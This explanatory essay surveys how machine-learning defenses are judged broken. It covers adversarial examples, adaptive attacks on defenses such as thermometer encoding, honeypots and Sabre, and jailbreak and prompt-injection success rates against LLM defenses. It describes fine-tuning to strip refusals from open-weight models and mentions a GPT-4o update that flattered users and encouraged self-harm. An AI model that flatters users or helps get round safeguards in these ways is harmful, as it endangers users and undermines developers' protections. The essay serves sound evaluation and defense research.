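# What counts as a broken defense when safeguards only raise attacker cost

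## Defenses, attacks and the kinds of partial result

In machine learning, a defense is a method meant to stop people from fooling, misusing or altering a model. Researchers test defenses by attacking them, and usually report each one as either broken or not broken. Many results fit neither label well, because the attack succeeds only in part or takes more resources than it would without the defense.

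In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) considered two image classifiers with different defenses. An attacker can fool both on the same share of images, but needs one second per image for the first and ten seconds for the second. The paper concluded that the second is no more robust than the first. Someone who scores defenses by how much work an attack takes would record a tenfold gain from the same measurements.

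### Attacks on a model's inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, the altered image must be close to the original, and the classifier must give it a wrong label. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and a common limit is 8 brightness levels out of 256, which leaves the two images looking the same to a viewer. To find the altered image, the attacker repeatedly works out which small change would most increase the classifier's error, makes that change, and brings the result back within the limit if it has gone over. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 repetitions, so an attack takes time to run, and a defense can increase that time.

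The 8-level limit is part of a threat model, the stated conditions of an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these conditions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or a specific one, such as "harmless" for malware. In a white-box threat model, the attacker knows the whole model, including its internal parameters. In a black-box one, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Capabilities cover what the attacker may change and what resources the attacker may use. Some limit is necessary, since an attacker free to do anything could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The limit must also be explicit, or no experiment could contradict the claim that the defense works.

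An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the particular defense, and the design can matter a great deal. Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defense, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. The string changes in jumps, so the usual search for adversarial examples has no useful direction to follow. The inventors combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. They reported that the model still labeled 80% of test images correctly under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to recover the missing direction, and the figure fell to 30%.

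Those percentages are robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. The tester runs every available attack on every test image, and an image counts as safe only if the model labels it correctly each time:

robust accuracy = (test images that no attack makes the model mislabel) ÷ (all test images)

Counting image by image matters because different attacks can fool a model on different images. If one attack fools a model on 30 images out of 100 and another fools it on 30 different ones, each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves 40%. That figure is still only an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy. Finding the true worst case would mean trying every permitted change to every image, which is far too many to test, so a better attack may lower the figure later.

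Attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker gets the result sought. If any wrong label counts as success, and the model made no mistakes before the attack, success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100%. A chatbot's output has no single correct label, so testers of chatbots usually report success rates. A success rate means little without a description of the attack used. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that draw out content a model's makers trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads, which set off actions its user never asked for). One of these defenses repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed, already known attacks got past defenses of this type as rarely as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search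 got past this one more than 95% of the time.

### Open weights and tampering

The attacks described so far leave the model itself unchanged, but an attacker can also modify an open-weight model, one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can publish a closed model later but cannot recall a published one. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) give two examples from OpenAI in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it has published the weights.

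A defense for an open-weight model is usually called a safeguard. Filters outside the model offer little protection because anyone running a downloaded copy can trivially disable them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). That leaves safeguards inside the weights, which an attacker can alter by fine-tuning, or further training on new data. One fine-tuning step is one update of the weights on one batch of that data. Many people fine-tune for harmless reasons, such as adapting a model to a language or a trade, but an attacker trains it on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Che (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, uses "tampering" for changes to either the weights or the internal activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer. Tamper resistance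 is how well a safeguard survives either kind of change.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's safety score before and after an attacker modifies the model. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if the second score stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. One of the scores is the error rate on multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Random guessing gets a quarter of these questions right. The paper also measures general ability, because a developer could achieve excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. The threat model limits the attacker's compute, for example to 500 fine-tuning steps. It excludes attackers who could use a significant fraction of the compute needed for the original training, because they could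 train an unprotected model instead.

An attacker of an image classifier may make only small changes, while a tampering attacker may change anything within a budget. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this onerous. If they are right, every safeguard in this field will fail against some attacker, and partial results are the norm.

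### Five kinds of partial result

A partial break is an attack that weakens a defense without eliminating its protection. Five kinds are worth distinguishing, though one attack may belong to several.

Sometimes the attack works as well as ever but needs more compute. In an invented example, fooling a plain classifier takes a minute of processor time per image, and fooling the defended one takes an hour. The pair of classifiers at one second and ten seconds is another example. Attacks can need a lot of compute even without a special defense. Nasr and colleagues describe a standard automated search for jailbreaks that runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each, or about 256,000 queries for one short string of text.

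A safeguard can also increase the data or skill an attack requires. For example, an attack that once needed 20 examples copied from a website might now need 5,000 written by a specialist. Measuring only processor hours would miss most of that difference. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks, through skilled developers and professional teams, to actors with resources like those of a model's developer. A safeguard might stop the lower tiers but not the top one. Skill can matter more than machinery. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers recruited through an online contest succeeded in every scenario they were given, including those where the fixed list of known attacks never worked.

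Other attacks work on only some inputs. An attack might fool a classifier on 40 photographs out of 100 and fail on the other 60 however long it runs. Something similar happened with Defense-GAN, which redraws each image with a generator network before classifying it. The redrawing is meant to remove any tampering. Athalye and colleagues evaded the defense 45% of the time. They also showed that the generator itself can draw adversarial examples, which a perfect redrawing step would leave unchanged. The actual step was imprecise and spoiled many of the attacks. Much of the remaining protection therefore came from this imprecision, which is a weak reason to expect the protection to last.

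A guarantee can be valid but weaker than claimed. For example, a classifier's developers might advertise protection against "any small change" when their proof, though sound, covers only changes of at most 2 brightness levels. Carlini and colleagues point out a similar limit in most robustness proofs, which apply only to one specific set of images.

SpecDef, a safeguard proposed in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), has a sound but narrow guarantee. It stretches some of the model's weight matrices and inserts layers that cancel the stretching, so the outputs stay the same but the error surface that fine-tuning descends becomes sharply curved. The largest safe step on such a surface is inversely proportional to its curvature, so training becomes provably very slow. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker with sufficient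 knowledge can restore fast training by increasing the model's size linearly. They state both results and claim nothing false, but a reader who remembered only the first would overestimate the protection.

Finally, an attack may succeed but leave the model less capable. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observed this in *TAMPERBENCH* with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. When they tuned an attack purely for harmful compliance, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged will comply with a dangerous request but may be unable to help with it. Hossain and colleagues therefore count tampering as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability, and in their main comparison they allow its MMLU-Pro score to drop by no more than a tenth.

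### Four rules for calling a defense broken

Under the claim rule, a defense is broken if an attack within its stated threat model disproves its published claim. Carlini and colleagues hold that success outside the threat model may be instructive but "is not a break of the defense". Under the baseline rule, a defense is broken if it protects no better than an undefended model or a simpler known method. Under the feasibility rule, it is broken if any attack with ordinary resources succeeds, however much the defense raised attacker cost. Under the graded rule, the judge scores a defense by the attacker cost it adds instead of calling it broken or unbroken. Casper (2025) used graded language in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, saying that careful selection of training data improves tamper resistance about tenfold.

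A single paper can apply more than one rule. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) set out to push each defense at least partly below its reported accuracy, which tests the defense's claims. They also reported that most of the defenses fell all the way to the accuracy of a baseline model, which is a more serious failure. Thermometer encoding fails on both counts because its robust accuracy of 30% is below both the reported 80% and the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

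The rules lead to different conclusions about a hypothetical safeguard. Suppose an attacker can strip the refusals from an unprotected open-weight model in 20 fine-tuning steps, and the best simple safeguard raises that to 100. The developers of a new safeguard claim that it withstands 300 steps. Another team then designs an adaptive attack that removes it in 400 steps, for $15 of rented computing, and leaves the model's abilities intact.

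| Rule | What the judge compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 400 steps needed, 300 claimed | Not broken |
| Baseline | 400 steps, against 100 for the simple safeguard and 20 for none | Not broken |
| Feasibility | A price of $15 | Broken |
| Graded | 400 steps, against 20 without protection | No verdict; a twentyfold increase in steps |

Each verdict depends on a different fact. If the claim had been 1,000 steps, the same safeguard with the same weights would be broken under the claim rule. A simple method that lasted 500 steps would reverse the baseline verdict, and a price of $15 million would probably reverse the feasibility verdict. The graded score appears more stable, but any flaw in its unit also affects the score, and the number of steps is an imperfect measure of cost.

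### Base rates

A new safeguard has usually been tested only by its authors. Until it has had a second-party test, meaning one by other people, outsiders often predict whether it will hold from a base rate, the share of past defenses that attackers broke. If attackers broke nine of the last ten, outsiders would give the new one poor odds, whatever results its own paper reports.

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that others quickly show that most proposed defenses against adversarial examples are incorrect. Nasr and colleagues describe the same trend in several neighboring fields, including work on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Because an attacker needs only one method that works, a defender has to show that none does, and researchers who test their own defense can easily stop looking too soon.

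The base rate of broken defenses depends on the rule for counting a defense as broken, as the best-known tallies, from 2018 and 2020, illustrate. Suppose second-party tests of ten safeguards show that all ten fell short of their published claims and that six protected no better than a simpler method. The base rate is 100% under the claim rule and 60% under the baseline rule. A reader deciding whether to believe the number in the next paper needs the 100% figure, but that figure would make them far too pessimistic about whether the next safeguard is likely to improve on existing methods. For that, they need the 60% figure.

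## The view that a defense is broken when its claim fails

The claim rule treats a defense paper as a set of statements that other people can check. According to Athalye and colleagues, a checkable statement gives the accuracy, the size of the changes an attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. Their example is 90% accuracy against an attacker who knows the whole model and changes no pixel by more than 0.031 of the brightness range, the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. The defense paper must also specify every setting, and preferably come with code and a trained model. An outsider can then run a new attack to test whether the accuracy figure holds.

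### Why the authors set the conditions

Under this rule, an attack counts only if it stays within the threat model that the defense's authors chose. Athalye and colleagues kept to that threat model for every defense they tested, though they note that ignoring it would often have been easy. An attacker who slightly exceeds the limit on pixel changes can often fool a model with an image that still looks normal. That success would not disprove the published figure, which covers only images within the limit.

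Judging a defense by its original claim prevents attackers from discrediting it by changing the task, and prevents its authors from answering a successful attack by adding conditions afterwards. It also means that an imperfect defense is not considered broken if its authors were candid about its limits. Athalye and colleagues made an adversarially trained model mislabel more than half of the test images, but they did not count adversarial training as broken, because the result was consistent with what its inventors had claimed.

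Verdicts of this type are also easy to agree on. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of every defense they attacked in their 2020 study. One group did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. People who disagree about whether a defense is useful can still agree that its accuracy is 5% and that its paper reported 57%.

Authors can set the conditions only within limits. Athalye and colleagues reject unrealistic threat models, and would at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and send it inputs. They also hold that a defense must resist future attacks within the threat model as well as existing ones. Otherwise, authors could protect any claim by narrowing it. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, discusses Sabre, a defense that processes each image before a classifier labels it. Sabre's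 authors had written that it was about as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones. They later told Carlini that they had meant only the specific attacks in their paper, which would mean that no new attack could break Sabre.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a paper makes a claim at all. Athalye and colleagues tested a method for detecting adversarial examples. Its developers had told them it was not a defense, but had also attacked it themselves and argued that it was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial images without taking the detector into account, and 97% of them passed as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Saying that there was no claim to break seems too generous, because the argument that the detector was hard to evade was specific and turned out to be false.

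### The cryptographic sense of a break

Cryptographers apply an especially strict version of the claim rule. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. Anyone can attack the cipher by brute force, which means trying every key. A good cipher is supposed to allow no faster attack, and cryptographers call a cipher broken if somebody finds one, even if nobody could ever carry it out.

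That happened to AES, the US government's standard cipher. For a decade, the best attacks on its 128-bit version worked only when it was cut to 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. Then Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, recovered the key of the full cipher in about 2^126.1 operations for the 128-bit version, 2^189.7 for the 192-bit version and 2^254.4 for the 256-bit version. These attacks are three to five times faster than brute force. On a machine that tests a billion billion keys per second, brute force against the 128-bit version would take up to 11 trillion years, and the new attack about 3 trillion. The new attack on that version also needs the decryptions of about 2^88 chosen messages. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that their results "do not threaten the practical use of AES in any way".

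The cryptographic meaning of "broken" confused people outside the field. When The Register (2011) used the word in a headline about the attack, so many readers complained that the site added an explanation of the term. In the article itself, The Register noted that no better cipher was available.

The strict usage warns users while the cipher is still safe. A method that beats brute force by a factor of four shows that the designers overlooked something, and later researchers may improve on it. This usage works well for the cipher because the claim is a number of operations, so anyone can see that the claim failed by a factor of about four and that the remaining protection is enormous.

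Defenses in machine learning rarely have the safety margin that ciphers do. If an attack disproves a claim of 80% accuracy, the defense is called "broken" whether its true accuracy is 79% or zero. Cryptographers also mean less by the word than outsiders do. They mean that a belief about the cipher was false, not necessarily that people should stop using it. Calling a machine learning defense broken in this sense, without giving the measured figure, omits the more useful half of the result.

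### Which version a tally should count

A claim applies to a particular version of a defense, and authors often change the defense after an attack. The honeypot defense is an example. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) trains a classifier to give a chosen label to any image that contains a small planted pattern. The pattern creates an easy shortcut for attackers searching for adversarial examples. Images found through the shortcut produce internal activations similar to the pattern's, so a detector can reject images whose activations closely match.

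They measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The lowest AUC they reported against existing attacks was 0.97.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02 without exceeding the original limit on pixel changes. The first attempt pursued two goals together, a wrong label and a low suspicion score, and lowered the AUC to 0.46. The defense's inventors had tried the same approach, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them. The second attempt worked at each step on whichever goal the image had not yet met. The detector then caught none of the adversarial images, even when set to reject 10% of normal ones. The attack took two and a half hours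 from when Carlini first looked at the code.

This completely broke the baseline version. The break was partial overall only because the inventors had meanwhile amended the defense, and Carlini did not analyze the new version. The main change was that the detector now compared a small random selection of activations, which the defender could keep changing. On a test with handwritten digits, Shan and colleagues found that this reduced one attack's success rate from nearly 90% to 40%. They conceded that the attacks "effectively break" the original design and described their results for the amendment as preliminary.

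A year later Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked a version with random selection. They raised the attack success rate from the originally reported 2% to 100%. Carlini co-wrote the paper, which nevertheless called the defense "previously-unbroken".

Someone counting broken defenses at the end of 2020 could therefore have listed honeypots as broken, as untested, or as two defenses with separate verdicts. The right choice depends on the purpose of the count. If readers want to know how far they can trust authors' own tests, the baseline version matters. A leading security conference had already accepted the paper when Carlini offered to test the defense, so the original evidence had satisfied both the authors and the reviewers. If readers want to know whether the published design works,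 the amended version matters, and the correct entry for 2020 was "untested" rather than "not broken", because nobody had yet tried to break that version.

Counting every version of a defense separately creates another problem. In 2024, Carlini broke four versions of Sabre's code, each by changing a single line or setting. Sabre's authors had released new code after each of the first three breaks. Counting four broken defenses would give one group's mistakes the weight of four independent research projects, so it is better to count Sabre once.

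Even then, it is hard to tell which version of Sabre the published claim applied to. Sabre's developers first said that rounding the pixel values was a necessary step, accidentally left out of the original code. They later released code without any rounding and said that it matched their experiments. Carlini ran this last version against the reference attack and measured 100% accuracy, whereas the paper had reported 93%, so he concluded that it could not be the code behind the published results. Athalye and colleagues ask for code and a trained model at publication because a claim can be tested only if it refers to a specific version of the defense.

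### A guarantee weaker than claimed

A mathematical proof does not exempt a defense from testing. Differential privacy is a guarantee about how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. Suppose that someone examines a model and guesses whether a certain photograph was in its training data. The true positive rate is how often the person says "yes" when the photograph was there, and the false positive rate is how often the person says "yes" when it was not. The guarantee limits the ratio between them:

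(true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate < e^ε

Here δ is a tiny allowance, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε and δ are both zero, a "yes" is equally likely whether or not the photograph was there, so the guess carries no information.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers claimed an ε of 0.21 with a δ of 0.00001, which would hold the ratio to about 1.23. The auditors trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits, and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabeled image. They guessed that a model had been trained on the extra image whenever its error on that image was below a threshold. This rule flagged 4,922 of the models trained on the image and 174 of the others. After a very cautious allowance for chance, the ratio was still at least 16,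 so ε had to be greater than 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The cause was a coding error. The method limits the influence of each training example, then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The code divided the limit by the batch size (the number of examples in one training step), which an earlier calculation had already taken into account. This made the noise too weak by a factor of the batch size, which was 4,096 in the audited setup. The method's developers accepted the finding and increased the noise. The auditors found that the correct amount made the model significantly less useful, so part of the method's impressive performance had come from the missing noise.

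The defense is clearly broken under the claim rule, and that verdict is valuable because people choose differential privacy for its guarantee. A false value of ε is a serious failure even if no one has been harmed by it. The audit reveals much less about how much protection remained. Its attack identified the extra image in only about 5% of the models trained on it, and did not extract any private data. But 2.79 is only a lower bound on ε, and the true value could be far higher, so the auditors could disprove the claim but not replace it with a better one.

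An audit that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because a defense can count as "not broken" under the claim rule merely because the available tests were too weak. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) audited models with a claimed ε of 1.27 that had deliberately been given too little noise. An audit based on the full trade-off between false alarms and misses caught the false claim when the true ε was 1.57, while audits based on ε and δ alone missed it even at 2.17. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a coding error like the one in Backpropagation Clipping. An earlier method detected the error only when the claimed ε was small, while a new one detected it at every setting tested.

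### Modest claims and bold ones

The main objection to the claim rule is that it can count a weak defense as unbroken because its claim was modest, and a stronger one as broken because its claim was bold. Cascade adversarial training, another 2018 defense, trains one model, creates adversarial examples against it, and adds them to the training data of a second model. The paper reports 16% accuracy when the attacker can change each pixel by about 4 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove this, so the defense is unbroken under the rule, even though ordinary adversarial training achieves over 70% under the same limit.

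Thermometer encoding is an even more awkward case for the claim rule. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 30% accuracy on the same set of images when the attacker could change pixels by twice as much, so it was clearly more robust than cascade training. Yet under the claim rule, thermometer encoding is broken because its inventors had reported 80%, while cascade training is not broken.

Part of this difference is deserved. Athalye and colleagues say the figure for cascade training is low because its authors tested it properly, with a strong attack. The rule usefully rewards careful testing and accurate reporting, but it also gives authors a reason to claim less than they believe. Under it, a defense with a claimed accuracy of 0% could never be broken. Authors can also revise a claim after publication, as Tamirisa and colleagues did with their safeguard for open-weight models.

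A supporter of the claim rule could reply that it was never meant to rank defenses. Once testing has established the true figures, anyone can compare 16% with 70% and choose the larger. This is correct for individual defenses but not for tallies, which list only the verdicts. Someone who saw only a list of broken and unbroken defenses would choose cascade training over thermometer encoding and be worse protected.

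### What the baseline rule repairs

Under the baseline rule, whether a defense is broken depends on what it adds, not on what its authors hoped to achieve. Cascade training is broken under this rule because a simpler known method does much better. The comparison can also be informative when a claim has failed, as with some of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

Mixup Inference blends each image with several others, has the model score every blend, and averages the scores. The blending is supposed to dilute any tampering. Its inventors reported about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack, but that attack averaged the results of several weak attempts. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack itself, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The underlying model had already been through a form of adversarial training and kept 42.5% without any blending, so nearly all the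 remaining protection came from the model. The 43.9% figure alone would therefore make the defense look much more effective than it was. Even the 1.4-point difference may be an overestimate, because Tramèr and colleagues thought a longer attack would probably lower the 43.9% further.

An attacker can add faint noise to a recording so that a speech recognizer transcribes a phrase nobody spoke. The temporal dependency defense transcribes an initial part of the recording separately and checks it against the start of the full transcript. The two should match for real speech, and the defense's inventors expected them to differ for a planted phrase. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial recordings that passed the check every time. They had set no limit on the noise, so a 100% success rate was expected, and the informative measure was how much noise they needed. The defense raised the median from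 41 units to 46, on a scale of 65,536. This made the attack slightly harder, by about 12%, but Tramèr and colleagues judged it no significant improvement on simple methods such as rounding the sound values.

Some defenses reduce the protection a model would otherwise have. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the model's output changes erratically and gives the usual search for adversarial examples no useful direction. The inventors reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for the defense alone and 50.0% when they added adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a useful direction by averaging over 20,000 random variations of each image. Their attack cut accuracy to 0% for the defense alone and 0.16% for the combination, while adversarial training by itself keeps over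 40% on a network of the same design.

They explain such results by arguing that adversarial training is only as good as the attack it uses. If a defense disrupts that attack during training, the model learns from weak adversarial examples and remains vulnerable to stronger attacks. Under the claim rule, k-Winners-Take-All and Mixup Inference would both count as defenses with false claims, although a developer who added Mixup Inference would have wasted some computing time, while one who added k-Winners-Take-All would have destroyed a working defense.

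### Choosing the baseline

The baseline rule also has a problem, because its result depends on which baseline is used. An undefended model is the easiest baseline to beat, and the best known alternative is the hardest. Researchers can also compare a combined defense with the same system without its new part. The results below all concern one standard set of small images and the 8-level limit, under which an attacker can reduce an undefended model's accuracy to about 0%. Adversarial training alone keeps accuracy at 47% in the tests by Athalye and colleagues and over 40% on the network that Tramèr and colleagues used.

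| Defense | Accuracy after the new attack | Against an undefended model | Against adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 9% | Better | Worse |
| ME-Net | 15% | Better | Worse |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 32% | Better | Worse |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 37% | Better | Worse |
| Mixup Inference on an adversarially trained model | 43.9% | Better | About the same |
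| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 0.16% | About the same | Worse |

ME-Net is the hardest of these to judge. It deletes random pixels from an image, reconstructs the picture from the rest, and trains its classifier on such reconstructions. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the classifier without the deletion and reconstruction, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. They called this remarkable for a model that had never trained on adversarial examples, and thought it supported the inventors' idea. But adversarial training alone produced a more robust classifier, and adding ME-Net to it made the result worse. A scientist looking for new ideas and an engineer choosing a product could reasonably disagree about whether ME-Net is broken.

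PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classification, is easier to judge. On its own, it is slightly better than no defense. But Athalye and colleagues found that it adds no robustness to a model that already has adversarial training, so anyone who can use that simpler method has no reason to use PixelDefend.

A strong existing defense is not always available as a baseline. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and that training on one type of change to an image gave only limited protection against others. For tasks like these, an undefended model may have been the only practical baseline, and small gains would deserve more credit than where a strong method exists.

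A claim of improvement over a baseline also depends on measuring the baseline correctly. The Sabre paper compared its defense with adversarial training on handwritten digits and reported that attacks on adversarial training succeeded over 70% of the time. Carlini says the correct figure is 11%. The error made Sabre appear to be a far larger improvement than it was, and readers who did not already know the right number could not have noticed.

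A later version of Sabre shows how much a simple baseline can matter. It rounded every pixel of a digit to pure black or pure white, and Carlini's attack succeeded only 21% of the time. But researchers had reported in 2017 that rounding alone held attackers to a 13% success rate.

Baselines also improve over time. Carlini criticized the Sabre paper for leaving out the methods that had overtaken adversarial training since 2018. A defense that beat every alternative when it was published may be worse than a standard method five years later, even if nobody has found a new attack on it. Comparing it with current methods helps someone choosing a defense today, but a historical tally is fairer if it compares each defense with the best method available when that defense appeared. Otherwise, almost every old defense would eventually count as broken.

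## The view that extra attacker cost is not security

Even if a defense meets its published claim and outperforms every simpler method, an attacker with a few rented processors may still defeat it. Under the feasibility rule, such a defense is broken, no matter how much time it added to the attack.

Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that "it is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially", for example to fewer than several thousand attack iterations. Nasr and colleagues took the same position on language models in a 2025 paper, later published at USENIX Security. They allow the attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They say that a defense lacks "true complexity-theoretic security", the kind that good ciphers are believed to have, if a cluster of graphics processors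 can overcome it in 24 hours. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both papers and the 2019 guide to testing defenses, so the three are not independent endorsements.

### Robustness without a clock

The view follows from how these researchers define robustness. One measure that Carlini and colleagues give is the classifier's average error on the worst permitted version of each image:

worst-case error = average over test images of max { L(f(x′), y) : D(x, x′) < ε }

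Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and x′ is an altered version. D is the distance between the two images, ε is the limit on that distance, and L is the size of the error in the classifier's output f(x′). The formula does not include the attacker's time, so a permitted change that fools the classifier counts in full whether finding it takes a second or a year. A defense that only disrupts the search does not remove any of these changes, and the next attacker may find them by another method.

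A tester who stops too early will mistake a slow attack for a failed one. Carlini and colleagues say that on common image sets with the 8-level limit, attacks with full knowledge of the model generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while attacks that can only query the model may need over 100,000 queries. They recommend doubling the number of iterations to check that the success rate no longer rises. They also note that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000, so surviving only the shorter attack is worth little.

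This definition suits some purposes better than others. Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to test a defense: to stop real attackers, to learn how badly a system could fail by accident, and to compare machines with people. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search might find it. In that case the attack is a way to find the fault, and how long it takes has no bearing on how dangerous the fault is. A real attacker, however, has a budget and may give up. Dismissing added cost in that setting requires the further assumption that the cost is too small to deter anyone who matters.

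### Exponential and constant-factor cost

Ciphers such as AES are considered secure even though brute force would eventually find any key, which seems to contradict this view. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They object only to treating a few days of processor time as comparable.

The two kinds of cost grow differently. A cipher's designer chooses the key length, k. As k grows, the work of encrypting a message rises slowly, as a polynomial in k, while the work of trying every key doubles with each added bit:

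defender's cost ≈ a × k^c

attacker's cost ≈ 2^k

Here a and c are constants. A defense that only slows an attack down gives a different formula:

attacker's cost ≈ m × T

T is the cost of attacking the undefended model, and m is a fixed multiplier, such as 60.

The table below compares them with invented but plausible numbers. It assumes that c is 2, that the attacker's machine tests a billion billion keys per second, and that the attack on the undefended model takes one minute. It also assumes that m rises in proportion to what the defender spends, which favors the machine learning defense.

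| Key length | Defender's relative cost | Time to try every key | Time to beat the machine learning defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 18 seconds | 1 hour |
| 80 bits | 1.6 | 14 days | 1.6 hours |
| 96 bits | 2.25 | 2,500 years | 2.25 hours |
| 128 bits | 4 | 11 trillion years | 4 hours |

If the work divides evenly, an attacker with 240 machines can cut the four hours back to one minute. No attacker could realistically buy enough machines to make an 11-trillion-year attack practical. If the 24-hour cluster had a thousand processors that each tested ten billion keys per second, it would try about 2^60 keys in a day and need about 2^68 days to try every 128-bit key.

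The wide margin also protects a cipher against better attacks. In 2011, an attack cut the work of breaking AES by a factor of about four, and AES stayed safe. Adding 20 bits to a cipher's key would make up for an attack that was a million times faster. Quantum computers could speed up the search far more, but *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) calculates that a 394-bit key would protect against them as well as a 128-bit key does against ordinary computers. If a safeguard multiplies attacker cost by 60, an attack that is 60 times faster removes all the added protection, and the defender has no key to lengthen.

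Ciphers are not certain to be secure. *On the security of AlphaEta* points out that standard ciphers are widely used because no efficient attack on them is known. Trust in ciphers and in machine learning defenses rests on attackers' failures so far, but a cipher has enough margin to withstand a much better attack.

A machine learning defense can also be far more expensive for its owner than a longer key. Adversarial training runs an attack during every training iteration, which makes training significantly more expensive, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). With a seven-step attack, each training update takes roughly eight times the usual computation. In return, fewer altered images can fool the model, which the feasibility view recognizes as a gain.

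SpecDef, the safeguard that slows fine-tuning by sharpening the model's error surface, comes closer to a cipher. Its developer can increase the curvature of a model with 20 billion parameters in under 15 seconds. Even with the best fine-tuning method of its type, the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so the developer can keep raising that number. But Rosati and colleagues proved that the attacker can avoid those steps by enlarging the model, and an adjustable setting gives cipher-like security only if attackers have no easier way around it.

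### An attack that was supposed to be impossible

Defenders can also badly misjudge how hard an attack would be. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defense that enlarges each image to a random size and places it at a random position inside a slightly larger frame. This gives 12,528 combinations, and even an attacker who knows the procedure cannot predict which one the classifier will use. Combined with adversarial training, the defense came second out of 107 in a competition at a leading machine learning conference.

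Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attack would take every combination into account, but that this was "computationally impossible" and "may not even converge". Their strongest tests used a fixed set of 21 combinations. On one standard classifier, the most damaging of these attacks reduced accuracy to 32.8%.

Athalye and colleagues reduced that figure to zero without changing any pixel by more than 8 brightness levels. They counted an image as a success only if the classifier got it wrong all ten times they tested it, with new random choices each time.

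At each step, their attack drew a few of the 12,528 combinations at random and made the small change that helped most on average across them. Drawing new combinations at each step kept the image from becoming fitted to a fixed set, which was the flaw in the 21-combination attack. The precision of such an average depends on how many combinations the attacker draws and hardly at all on how many exist, just as a pollster needs about the same sample for a large country as for a small one. Against another randomized defense, Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough.

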